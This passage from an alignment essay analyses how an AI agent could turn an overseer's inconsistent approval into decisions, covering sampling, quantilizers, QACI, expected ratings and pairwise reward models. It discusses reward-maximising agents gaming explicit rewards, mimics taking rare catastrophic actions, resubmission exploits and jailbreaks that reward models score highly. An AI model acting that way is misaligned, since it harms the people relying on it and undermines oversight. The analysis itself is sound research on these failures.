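### Weak preference and no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the answers people give when training AI systems into four types, each to be handled differently. They applied this scheme to the 44 pairs of inconsistent scores for identical chatbot responses described earlier.

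| Type of answer | Where it comes from | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person builds a view from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the task, or the form distorts the answer | Fix the form or screen the annotators | 4 |
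| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may be weak | Use it for training | 1 |

The counts depend heavily on how the researchers separated the first two types. They call an inconsistent answer a non-attitude if the material gives no plausible basis for a preference, as with a routine greeting, and a constructed preference if there are real considerations to weigh. They report that every inconsistency on generic material was a non-attitude, but this follows almost directly from the definition. A person might consistently prefer brisk greetings to effusive ones and still mis-score one of them. The scheme also has no category for someone who deliberately mixes their answers.

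The main argument for the scheme is that random-utility models can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Suppose an annotator chooses response A over response B 75% of the time. Under the logistic formula, A scores higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. That may be the right difference for an annotator who finds A slightly better. But an annotator with no preference who picks the left-hand response 75% of the time produces the same data if A is always on the left. The reward model then learns to score A higher, even though the choices reflected only A's position on the screen.

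Ghafouri and colleagues say that the four types of answer need different treatment, not just a noise model with more parameters. They accept that richer models exist, such as those that give each annotator their own level of noise and each item its own difficulty. But the designer can't tell from a noise parameter whether an answer contains no information about the person's values or contains information that depends on the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that inconsistent annotators tend to give more lenient harm ratings, which a model with symmetric noise would miss.

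The point about leniency is weak, because a richer model can give each annotator a bias as well as a noise level. The point about treatment is stronger, but it concerns data more than models. A model with a term for position can detect a habit of choosing the left-hand option if A appears on the left half the time, but if A is always on the left, neither a richer model nor a better taxonomy can separate that habit from a preference for A.

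### Five explanations of a 70/30 record

If successive answers are independent, each explanation gives Hugh's record the same probability. But what the designer should do with the 30 rejections depends on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | How it produces 70/30 | What to do with the rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Hugh favours the contract but misreports his view 30% of the time | Remove them |
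| Random utility | Hugh wants the contract signed on 70% of occasions | Keep them, and decide which occasions count |
| No opinion | Hugh has a habit of pressing "approve" | Discard them, and the approvals too |
| Considerations | Seven of Hugh's ten considerations favour signing | Keep them, and find out what prompted them |
| Deliberate mixing | Hugh wants a 70/30 mixture | Keep them, because the proportion is his answer |

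If the rejections are errors, Hugh's most common answer is a good guide to what he wants, and asking him more times makes it a better one. If he errs because the two options are close in value, a mistake also does him little harm. A slip can do far more harm, since it is just as likely when the stakes are high.

The same majority rule can seriously mislead Arthur if Hugh considers different things each time he answers. Suppose Hugh accepts the contract unless he remembers the penalty clause, which he does three times in ten. His most common answer is then to accept, because he usually forgets the clause. Arthur would do better to remind him of it and ask again.

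If Hugh has no opinion, no summary of his answers will reveal what he wants. A predictor could perfectly learn his habit of choosing a button by its position, but Arthur would then be signing contracts based on where the button was.

### Tests that would separate them

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether answers are consistent over time, across wordings and across orders of presentation. They treat inconsistency over time as a sign of non-attitudes, but all five explanations predict some inconsistency over time. To tell the explanations apart, the designer has to change something about the question as well as repeat it.

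The easiest way to check whether someone lacks an opinion is to offer a "no view" button, although a busy person who has an opinion may press it too. Swapping the positions of the buttons would show whether someone tends to press the nearer one.

The designer could also remind Hugh of the penalty clause only some of the times he is asked about the contract. If Hugh's answers depend on what comes to mind, the reminder should make him reject the contract more often. Recording his reasons would help if he gives them both before and after he answers.

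Asking him the same question three times in a row, and telling him beforehand, keeps his mood nearly constant. If he still switches, and says he meant to, deliberate mixing becomes a more likely explanation. A more direct test is to let him choose the proportions in which to mix his answers, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did with urns. Removing the option to reject is also a more direct test, because under both random utility and Luce's rule, this cannot make him less likely to approve.

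To look for plain errors, the designer could offer Hugh two versions of the contract that differ only in price. Choosing the more expensive one would almost certainly be a mistake. The time he takes to choose may also help. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that a single choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers an option, but that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. A slow answer is therefore consistent with a weak preference, though Hugh could also have been interrupted.

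Even the order of the existing answers contains some information. If Hugh's hundred answers were independent, he would switch answers about 42 times. Many fewer switches would suggest a mood or a consideration that lasts for several askings, while many more would suggest that he remembers his earlier answers and is balancing them.

These tests can give different results for different questions, because Hugh may have a firm view on invoices, mixed feelings about contracts and no opinion on office stationery.

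## Defining approval as a probability distribution

A designer who can't tell why Hugh's answers vary can still record how often he gives each one. The approval function is then a stochastic map, which returns the distribution of answers that Hugh might give to an input, for some chosen mix of the states he might be in. For the contract, it returns "approve 0.7, reject 0.3".

The distribution fully describes Hugh's answers to one question. It doesn't show how his answers to different questions are related, or determine what Arthur should do.

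### Two overseers with the same approval rates

Suppose action A is to cancel the company's old insurance and action B is to buy a new policy. A moody overseer is in a strict mood half the time and rejects both actions. The rest of the time he is lenient and approves both. A coin-tossing overseer decides on each action with a separate fair coin toss. Each overseer approves A half the time and B half the time, so the same stochastic map describes the two overseers.

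| Verdicts | Moody overseer | Coin-tossing overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves both | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Approves A, rejects B | 0 | 1/4 |
| Rejects A, approves B | 0 | 1/4 |
| Rejects both | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each row is a deterministic map, so each column is a random function, that is, a probability distribution over whole maps. In *A Model of Stochastic Memoization and Name Generation in Probabilistic Programming*, Kaddar and Staton (2023) write the type of a stochastic map as *a* → Prob(*b*) and that of a random function as Prob(*a* → *b*). We sample from a stochastic map by choosing a question and then drawing an answer, whereas with a random function we draw the answers to all possible questions at once and then look up the one we want.

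A random function always determines a stochastic map. *Representation of Markov chains by random maps* (2012) gives the condition: a distribution ν over maps represents a stochastic map *p* if, for every input *x* and every set *U* of outputs,

*p*(*U*|*x*) = ν({*g* : *g*(*x*) ∈ *U*}).

The probability of an answer is the total probability of the maps that give it. Approval rates don't determine the probabilities of the individual maps, however. Suppose an overseer approves both of two actions with probability *t*, neither with probability *t*, and each one alone with probability ½ − *t*. Each action then has an approval rate of ½ for any *t* from 0 to ½.

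If Arthur draws a separate answer for each action, he will leave the company uninsured a quarter of the time, as the coin-tossing overseer would but the moody one never would. Separate distributions also keep Arthur from using one answer to predict another. If the moody overseer approves A, he is certain to approve B, whereas the coin-tosser's approvals of A and B are independent. Losing the connection between answers does no harm if Arthur takes only one action and judges each candidate on its own distribution.

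Recording a stochastic map for 20 yes-or-no questions takes 20 probabilities, but recording the full random function takes 1,048,575, one fewer than the number of possible sets of answers. In practice, a designer would model a few moods or measure only the pairs of actions that matter. Measuring a single pair can be quick. The coin-tosser's two verdicts differ half the time, so the chance that they would match in all of seven separate sittings is under 1%. But the overseer has to give both verdicts in the same sitting, and he may then approve B only because he has just approved A.

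### From a distribution to an action

One action's distribution is plainly better than another's if, for every possible rating, the action is at least as likely to get that rating or higher. Usually neither distribution is better in this way. In the earlier example, Hugh rated action *a* 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0, and always rated action *b* 0.58. Action *a* is more likely to get at least 0.6, but *b* is more likely to get at least 0.5.

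The designer can settle such cases by summarising the distributions, passing them to a later stage that makes the choice, or having Arthur draw an answer at random and act on it.

### Drawing an answer at random

If Arthur samples from Hugh's distribution, he signs seven in ten contracts like this one and refuses the rest. That is right if Hugh wants a 70/30 mixture, but if Hugh's rejections are mistakes, Arthur copies them. Sampling also isn't the best way to predict what Hugh would say if asked now, since a sampled answer matches his 58% of the time and always answering "approve" matches it 70% of the time.

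The argument for sampling is that it keeps Arthur's behavior close to a person's. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a way to train for this. Hugh and Arthur both perform a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which output came from whom. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh, not for its effects on the world. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a catastrophic action would help Eva identify Arthur.

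The pressure on Arthur to avoid rare disasters is weak, though. Suppose Hugh never deletes the company's accounts, and Arthur does so once in a thousand tasks. Eva, comparing one output from each, would guess right 50.05% of the time instead of 50%, so Arthur would lose almost nothing by deleting them. The essay also suggests rejecting any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's, which would catch the deletion. If Hugh also deletes the accounts once in a thousand tasks, neither safeguard works, because a perfect mimic would delete them just as often.

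The essay also has Hugh try to pass as Arthur while still completing the task, since Arthur may be unable to copy Hugh's usual way of working. Arthur then learns the distribution of Hugh's behavior when Hugh works in a way a machine can imitate, which may differ from his usual one.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a condition under which sampling from the distribution of human actions is the only safe rule. A machine has an explicit reward for each action and a record of how often people take each one. An action's true value is its explicit reward plus an unknown part, *I*. The only constraint on *I* is that its average over the actions people take is at least −*k*. Under this condition, matching the human distribution exactly guarantees an average true value of at least the average explicit reward of human actions minus *k*, and no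 other strategy guarantees any minimum.

For example, suppose Hugh takes each of two actions half the time, while Arthur takes one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Let *I* be −*M* for the action Arthur favours and +*M* for the other. The average of *I* is zero for Hugh and −0.6*M* + 0.4*M* = −0.2*M* for Arthur. Since *M* can be as large as we like, so can the difference between these averages.

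The example requires an action with an enormous hidden benefit to balance the one with an enormous hidden cost. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer, which ranks the actions people take by explicit reward and samples from the top fraction *q*. It takes no action more than 1/*q* times as often as people do. With *q* = 0.1, Hugh's one-in-a-thousand disaster could happen at most one time in a hundred.

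Carey also compared the methods on three simulated tasks. Agents that maximised the explicit reward exploited it and performed badly on all three. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two tasks, but on the third, in which a robot hops forward, a quantilizer that sampled from the top 1% of human attempts did substantially better.

All these results take the quality of the human distribution as given. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a quantilizer needs a base distribution that we can sample from many times without ever getting a bad output. Hugh's distribution fails that test if he gives a disastrous answer one time in a thousand. Hugh might take a year to make a thousand decisions, but Arthur might make that many in a morning, so a disastrous answer could come up much sooner.

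### Fixing the random draw

Sampling has another weakness if people can repeat a request. Suppose Hugh would approve some payment only 1% of the time. A person who wants the payment can resubmit the request until Arthur happens to draw an approval. The chance of getting at least one approval is 63% within 100 attempts and 95% within 300.

Programmers can fix this by making the random choice once for each question. They can store the first answer or compute it from a fixed seed. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws.

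*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) describes a programming language for probability models that includes the storing version as a feature called stochastic memoization. Two calls to a memoized fair coin always agree, whereas two ordinary tosses agree only half the time. Kaddar and Staton give the example of a function that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In one run, calling it twice with the input 0 gives 0.43 and then 0.72 without memoization, but 0.43 both times with it.

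Memoization turns a stochastic map into a random function *F* such that *F*(*x*) has the original distribution for every *x* (*Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming*, 2022). It draws separately for each input, so applying it to the approval rates for A and B always gives the coin-tossing overseer. The stochastic map no longer contains the moody overseer's pattern, so memoization can't recover it.

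A programmer could instead draw one number *u* between 0 and 1 and have Arthur approve every action whose approval probability exceeds *u*. A and B, at 0.5 each, would then always get the same verdict, as they would from the moody overseer. This match is a coincidence, because the rule would also give the same verdict to two actions at 0.5 that Hugh sees as alternatives, where he approves one exactly when he rejects the other.

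To reproduce the real pattern, the designer has to sample one of Hugh's states and answer every question as Hugh would in that state. This requires a model of his states, and it means Arthur gets either a strict Hugh or a lenient Hugh until the designer samples again.

Fixed numbers also help when the designer retrains the predictor. Suppose each question has its own fixed *u*, and Hugh's estimated approval probability rises from 0.70 to 0.71 for each of a large set of questions. Only 1% of the verdicts change, compared with about 42% if *u* were drawn again for each question.

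However, a seed fixes the answer only for a particular string of text. Someone who rewords the payment request gets a new draw, so a hundred rewordings work as well as a hundred resubmissions would without a seed, unless Arthur can recognise requests that mean the same thing. If the fixed draw is the disastrous answer Hugh would give one time in a thousand, Arthur will repeat it every time that question comes up.

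Ought's plan to have its question-answering system store and reuse people's responses also fixes the draw. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* reports that this worked very well on one task, evaluating expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After people had worked through two small examples, the stored actions handled all later expressions, including infinite loops. Each step in that task has a correct answer, so it hardly matters whose answer the system stored, but there may be no correct answer to whether a contract should be approved.

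Goodman and colleagues also define an intermediate version, in which each call may reuse an earlier value or draw a new one. At a middle setting, the second call repeats the first answer half the time and otherwise draws again. With Hugh's 0.7, two answers would then match 79% of the time, compared with 58% if each were drawn afresh and 100% if the first were fixed. This may be a fair model of a man who half remembers the contract, but an applicant who kept asking could still get a different answer.

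### QACI, a design that keeps the distribution

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) passes the distribution on and summarises it only at the end. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson define an AI's goal as one long mathematical expression. Nobody could compute its value exactly, so the plan relies on a capable AI to estimate it well.

The expression refers to a real event. Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates a large random file, and a user called Hugh reads it and saves a reply some time later, perhaps a week later. The file is random so that it is almost certainly unique and therefore identifies this moment in the history of the universe.

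The expression ranges over possible universes, each with its own starting state and physics, and over possible ways of finding the file in each. Simpler ways of finding it get more weight. Two other large pieces of data, one from before the file and one from between the file and the AI's launch, help pick out the right world. These might include a copy of Wikipedia.

The expression then replaces the random file, in the mathematics only, with a question of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions". This defines a counterfactual, namely what Hugh would have replied if the file had contained that question. The expression models how the altered world would develop and identifies a reply by a cryptographic signature that ties it to the question. The result is a distribution over replies.

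Hugh's reply should be a piece of formal mathematics that gives each action available to the AI a score from 0 to 1. Evaluating every reply turns the distribution over replies into a distribution over scorings. The expression then combines these scorings into one, and the AI looks for an action that scores well under it.

In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake explains that keeping the whole distribution of replies at this stage, though less simple than keeping only the one with the most weight, lets the user go on to the next reply if the first is unsatisfactory. For example, if the top reply contains a typing error and doesn't parse as mathematics, the process can discard it and use others. Hugh's reply can also be a formula for asking his counterfactual self further questions and filtering the answers by any test he writes.

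This is a good reason to keep spare answers, but it has little to do with respecting Hugh's mixed feelings. A rash scoring parses as well as a careful one, so it keeps its weight in the final combination unless Hugh has written a test that excludes it.

Leake and Persson suggest two ways to combine the scorings and don't firmly choose between them. The simpler one is a weighted average. Suppose scorings with 90% of the weight give action A 0.50 and action B 0.60, and scorings with the other 10% give A 1 and B 0. A's average is 0.55 and B's is 0.54, so A ranks higher even though scorings with 90% of the weight favour B. Leake hopes that scorings that come from looking in a random wrong place will have little effect on the average. That is plausible if such scorings don't systematically favour any action, but a small group of extreme scorings that agree can outweigh a large group of moderate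 ones. Leake suggests exploring improvements such as giving less weight to extreme scores and giving each scoring a limited number of votes.

The alternative is Rose, a bargaining rule that treats the scorings as negotiating parties and is meant to limit what any of them can gain by threatening the others. It responds to the concern that a hostile AI elsewhere in the possible universes might plant forged replies. Hugh is not making threats when he has a bad day, so his variability is no reason to prefer bargaining.

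The weights also don't measure how often Hugh would give each reply. Some of the spread comes from uncertainty about physics, and some from uncertainty about where the file and the reply are. Hugh's own variation contributes because different futures can follow the question, but the weights of those futures also depend on other things, such as how simple a program can extract the reply. In the version of physics that Leake and Persson sketch, the weight of a future moment falls with the square of its distance from the question. All else equal, a reply that Hugh saves after one day would count about sixteen times as much as an equally likely one that he saves after four. This difference wouldn't arise if he always had to save his reply at the same moment.

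Leake and Persson partly separate these sources. For each way of locating the question, they rescale the scorings to a total weight of 1, so that a world doesn't lose influence because its replies are hard to find. Within each world, uncertainty about the reply's location is still mixed with uncertainty about what Hugh would write. Even if he always wrote the same reply, the expression could produce a spread of scorings, because some weight would fall on wrong worlds and on data he never wrote.

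## Defining approval as an average rating

Like the simpler version of QACI, approval-directed agents combine Hugh's possible ratings into a weighted average. If P(*r*|*a*) is the probability that Hugh would give action *a* the rating *r*, the action's expected approval is

E[rating | *a*] = Σᵣ *r* P(*r*|*a*),

and Arthur chooses the *a* with the largest total.

Each action now has exactly one score, however much Hugh's ratings vary, so the approval function is deterministic again. Nobody can get a better result for a low-scoring payment request by resubmitting it.

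The average also reflects how strongly Hugh approves, unlike a count of approvals. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval, although ratings of the abortion policy could be much more polarised. If supporters of the abortion policy rate it 10 out of 10 and opponents rate it 0, while supporters of the traffic policy rate it 6 and opponents rate it 4, the averages are 6 and 5.2. The average doesn't show how polarised the ratings are, though, because a policy that everyone rates 6 has the same average as the abortion policy.

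Arthur also doesn't need to know why he is unsure of a rating, because the expected rating accounts for both the variation in Hugh's ratings and Arthur's ignorance of their average. If Arthur thinks Hugh's ratings of an action are equally likely to average 0.8 or 0.4, the action's expected rating is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if Arthur knew that Hugh's ratings varied around an average of 0.6.

### Variation and ignorance at the same odds

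Suppose Hugh approves the weekly catering order on 60% of days. He also has a settled view of a new supplier, which he would either approve every day or reject every day, and Arthur thinks approval is 60% likely. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, both decisions have an expected approval of 0.6, but it isn't obvious that Arthur should treat them alike.

If Arthur has to decide once, immediately and without asking, he has no reason to treat them differently. But often he can ask. Let the alternative be to put the decision off, which Hugh always rates 0.5. If Arthur asks about the supplier, he has a 60% chance of going ahead with a rating of 1 and a 40% chance of falling back on 0.5, which averages 0.8. Asking is therefore worth 0.2. Asking about the catering is worth nothing if Arthur's target is Hugh's approval across all his ordinary days, because Arthur already knows that it is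 0.6. (If the target is Hugh's verdict today, asking is worth 0.2 there as well.)

The two decisions also differ if Arthur makes each of them a hundred times without getting feedback. He can expect 60 approvals for the catering, give or take five, but will get either a hundred or none for the supplier. A designer who minds complete failure more than a mediocre record would want Arthur to be more careful with the supplier, but Arthur has no reason to be if he considers only expected approval.

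Defining approval as an average rating also gives Arthur little reason to ask when he is sure of himself. If he is 99.9% sure that Hugh will approve, asking raises the expected rating by only 0.0005, so even a small drop in rating for interrupting Hugh outweighs the gain. Arthur will make the same calculation when he is wrongly sure. In *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also consult him when he only thinks he knows. Hugh can arrange this by rating "ask me first" above acting.

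### The bridge

Expected approval can also lead to very bad decisions if Hugh chooses his ratings carelessly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. The natural way to rate is to give the best action 1 and everything else 0. The best action is to cross if the bridge is sound and to take a detour otherwise.

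| | Bridge sound (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, others 0: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1, others 0: detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded ratings: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded ratings: detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With the all-or-nothing ratings, Arthur drives across. He has predicted Hugh correctly, since Hugh would probably choose to cross. But an unnecessary detour gets the same rating as driving into the river.

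One of Christiano's two proposed remedies is for Hugh's ratings to reflect how good or bad the outcomes are, with a very low rating for driving onto an unsafe bridge and only a small penalty for too much caution. In the lower half of the table, the penalty for the detour is 0.005, and Arthur takes it. He would cross if Hugh rated the detour below 0.99, which would mean that avoiding the detour was worth a 1% risk of collapse.

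The other remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it. Hugh then gives crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Since Arthur doesn't know this, crossing gets 0 even if the bridge is safe, and the detour gets 1. This works with all-or-nothing ratings, but Hugh has to know what Arthur knew. If he wrongly assumes that Arthur had inspected the bridge, he will give crossing a 1.

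Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. A good reason to combine them is that Arthur may also be unsure how much risk Hugh tolerates. If Arthur thinks it 80% likely that Hugh would accept a 1% chance of collapse, all-or-nothing ratings of the decision give crossing an average of 0.8 and the detour 0.2, so Arthur drives across again. Graded ratings would give more weight to the 20% chance that Hugh would not accept the risk.

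Graded ratings require a precision that few people have. A scale from 0 to 1 has to cover both a short delay and a fatal collapse, so almost every ordinary difference falls near the top. If the chance of collapse were one in 100,000, Arthur's choice would depend on whether Hugh rated the detour above or below 0.99999. Even 0.995 is hard to tell from 0.99 if Hugh's ratings vary. If their standard deviation from day to day is 0.05, the average of a hundred independent ratings has a standard error of 0.005, as large as the difference between the two.

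In *Optimizing with comparisons*, also on Arbital, Christiano raises the same difficulty about scores in general. Hugh's scores have to be sensitive to slight differences in quality, or Arthur has no reason to make small improvements. They also have to be extremely consistent, and it is hard for them to be both.

### The scale behind the average

Both sets of ratings in the table rank crossing above the detour if the bridge is sound and below it if it isn't. Only the sizes of the gaps between ratings differ, but this reverses Arthur's decision. An average rating is therefore meaningful only if ratings measure value on a fixed scale, where equal gaps always represent equal differences in value.

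The same thing happens with ratings out of ten. Hugh rates action A 7 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and he always rates action B 5. A's average is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, below B's 5, so Arthur takes B, even though Hugh would rate A higher than B on most days. Squaring every rating keeps them in the same order (0, 25, 49), but A's average becomes 0.6 × 49 = 29.4 and B's becomes 25, so Arthur takes A.

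A less drastic change can reverse the choice. If Hugh had rated B a 4, B would still have fallen between A at its worst and A at its best, but A would have won by 4.2 to 4. Doubling all the ratings or adding three to each can't reverse the choice because the gaps stay in proportion, but any change that stretches one part of the scale more than another might.

So the designer needs to know whether B is more than 60% of the way from A at its worst to A at its best. The standard way to find out is to ask Hugh whether he would choose B for certain over a 60% chance of the good version of A and a 40% chance of the bad one. His answers to enough such questions define a scale on which averaging makes sense. However, people also choose inconsistently between lotteries that are close in value, as the experiments on repeated choices showed.

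Money could also serve as a fixed scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1, whereas five dollars is worth five times as much as one. They had five people look at more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses and say how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. One person gave 6.34 for a pair where the worse response to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a pair where both responses were accurate but one was more informative. The raters reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only picking the better response.

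A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response people preferred. Some advantage was to be expected, since the other model was not trained on amounts. Models trained on the amounts also did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is stronger evidence that the amounts contain useful information.

Money has its own problems as a scale. Nobody in the experiment actually paid, and the method assumes that each extra dollar matters equally. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to make people comparable, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. That last assumption wouldn't matter if Hugh were the only rater.

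Hugh could still use the scale differently on different days. Christiano finds that his own sense of how good an action is depends on what the system can do and what the alternatives were. If Hugh gives a mediocre proposal a 7 after a morning of terrible ones, his average combines ratings made by different standards.

### Picking the highest of many noisy ratings

So far, Arthur has known each action's average rating. Usually he would have to estimate it from a few ratings, and choosing the action with the highest estimate introduces another error, even if each rating is right on average.

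Suppose 100 actions are equally good, each with a true average rating of 0.5. Hugh rates each once, and his ratings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top rating will be about 0.75, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the true average. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the expected highest of *n* draws from a standard normal curve as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the curve. For *n* = 100, this gives 2.49.

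This is the "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler (2006) describe in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With only three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This average overshoot grows slowly as options are added and never exceeds √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations, or about 5.3 for a million options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same bound to analyse chatbots that generate several responses and keep the best. The overshoot is also smaller when the options really differ in value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their simulation results.

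If the hundred actions are equally good, choosing the luckiest does no harm. The harm comes when Arthur compares it with an action he has measured better. If he knows from long experience that Hugh's average rating for a familiar action is 0.6, he will usually pass it over for a new one that he thinks is worth 0.75 but is really worth 0.5. The more erratic Hugh's ratings of a type of action are, the more often an action of that type will rank highest.

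A mood that raises or lowers all of Hugh's ratings equally doesn't affect which of the hundred new actions wins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes this in its model of selection by splitting each candidate's error into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that one. Only the second part can make a candidate win by luck. But if Hugh rated the new actions on a cheerful afternoon and the familiar one on other days, the shared part will favour all the new actions over the familiar one.

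Averaging more ratings reduces the problem. If Hugh rates every action on 25 separate days, the standard deviation of each average falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the highest average overshoots by 0.05 instead of 0.25. But this takes 2,500 ratings. Hugh would need far fewer if he rated only the winner again. Arthur would then ignore the rating that made it the winner and use only the new ratings, which have no upward bias.

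Arthur can also correct the estimate without further ratings by shrinking it towards the average for all the actions. In the version that *SAGE* (2026) applies to a system that improves its own prompts, the corrected estimate is

μ + *b*(*y* − μ), with *b* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²),

where *y* is the observed rating, μ is the overall average, *s* is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the standard deviation of the actions' true averages. With μ = 0.5, *s* = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, *b* is 0.2, so a rating of 0.75 shrinks to 0.55. If the actions don't differ at all, τ = 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0.5.

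When every action's rating is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers Arthur's expectations without changing his ranking. When some ratings are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the ranking. In this example, a single rating of 0.8 shrinks to 0.56, while an average of 0.65 over 25 days shrinks only to about 0.63, so the second action ranks higher.

Hu and Tang tested such corrections on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In separate runs with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over their rivals was about 5 points too high, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points.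 But more cautious rules for accepting a rewrite, including one based on shrinkage, didn't produce better final instructions than keeping the best scorer. These scores came from questions with right answers, not human approval, but Hu and Tang point out that chatbots trained on human feedback have a corresponding problem when they find outputs that the reward model overrates.

### What pairwise choices recover

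Developers often ask people which of two responses is better instead of asking for numerical ratings. Christiano finds such comparisons much easier to make than ratings. For most of the uses he had in mind, he thought it would be fine to ignore how much better one option was. The bridge is a difficult case for that view, because someone who knew the bridge's condition would prefer crossing to the detour 99 times in 100.

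A reward model trained on comparisons still gives each response a numerical score, but this score is generally not an average rating when people's choices depend on something missing from the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call the missing information hidden context, which includes Hugh's hidden state and, if the data come from many people, the identity of the person answering.

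They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options equally common, and fit scores using the usual logistic formula. The resulting ranking is the one given by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others:

BC(*a*) = the average, over all options *b*, of the probability that people choose *a* over *b*.

(An option counts as beating itself half the time.) We can adapt a small example from their proof to Hugh's contract. Hugh can sign it, amend it or wait, and the value he sees in each depends on his state.

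| Hugh's state | Share of days | Sign | Amend | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Doubtful | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Gloomy | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average value** | | **6** | **2.8** | **2** |
| **Borda count** | | **0.57** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

Signing has more than twice the average value of amending, and Hugh prefers it to either alternative on 60% of days. But the reward model scores amending highest, because amending beats waiting on 90% of days and signing beats waiting on only 60%. If the developer had excluded waiting, which Hugh rarely wants, from the comparisons, signing would have scored highest.

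Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average on a different scale. It replaces an option's value in each state with the share of options that the option beats, then averages those shares over the states. When Hugh is confident, signing gets the top rank whether he values it at 10 or at 3.1. Like squaring the ratings, this change of scale preserves their order, but the new scale depends on the pool of options.

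Large values therefore count for less than they would in an average of ratings. This gives some protection against a few people with extreme views, but it is bad for a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college, most of whom come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts those who need the money. Similarly, if Hugh remembers a ruinous penalty clause on a few days, his alarm on those days lowers the contract's score no more than a mild dislike would.

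The ranking matches average value if the fluctuations are independent and have the same distribution for every option, as they might if Hugh only made random errors. It goes wrong when his state affects some options more than others.

A better way of fitting the scores can't fix this in general. Suppose waiting is always worth 0. Signing could be worth 3 on half of days and −1 on the other half, for an average of 1. Or it could be worth 1 on half of days and −3 on the other half, for an average of −1. In both cases, Hugh chooses signing over waiting half the time, so any method that relies only on these comparisons must give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one.

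A developer can look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to output a distribution of values for each response instead of a single score. The spread is meant to reflect hidden context, not a lack of training data, so it needn't shrink to zero even with unlimited data. They tested this on comparisons in which half the labels depended on which response was more helpful and half on which was less harmful, without telling the model which criterion applied. For 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The researchers had used another AI model to relabel half the data so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion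 applied, which made the hidden context stronger than in the original data.

Ranking by the worst 1% gives up expected approval for caution. It would make Arthur take the detour at the bridge if the chance of a collapse were slightly above 1%, even if he had no idea how bad a collapse was compared with a delay. But it would also make him avoid any action that Hugh rejects on two days in a hundred, including one that Hugh loves on the other 98 and rejects only by pressing the wrong button.

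## Defining approval as a majority vote, a median or the likeliest answer

If Hugh presses the wrong button on two days in a hundred, his usual verdict is still obvious from the other 98. A designer can define approval as the verdict Hugh gives more than half the time, so that rare slips don't affect it. When there are more than two possible answers, the designer can instead use the median (the middle answer) or the mode (the likeliest one).

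The three definitions agree when there are only two possible verdicts, except in ties, but they can differ when there are three. If Hugh approves the contract 40% of the time, asks for amendments 35% of the time and rejects it 25% of the time, the most likely answer is to approve, the median is to ask for amendments, and no answer has a majority. An answer with the most votes but less than half of the total has a plurality, though people often call it the majority.

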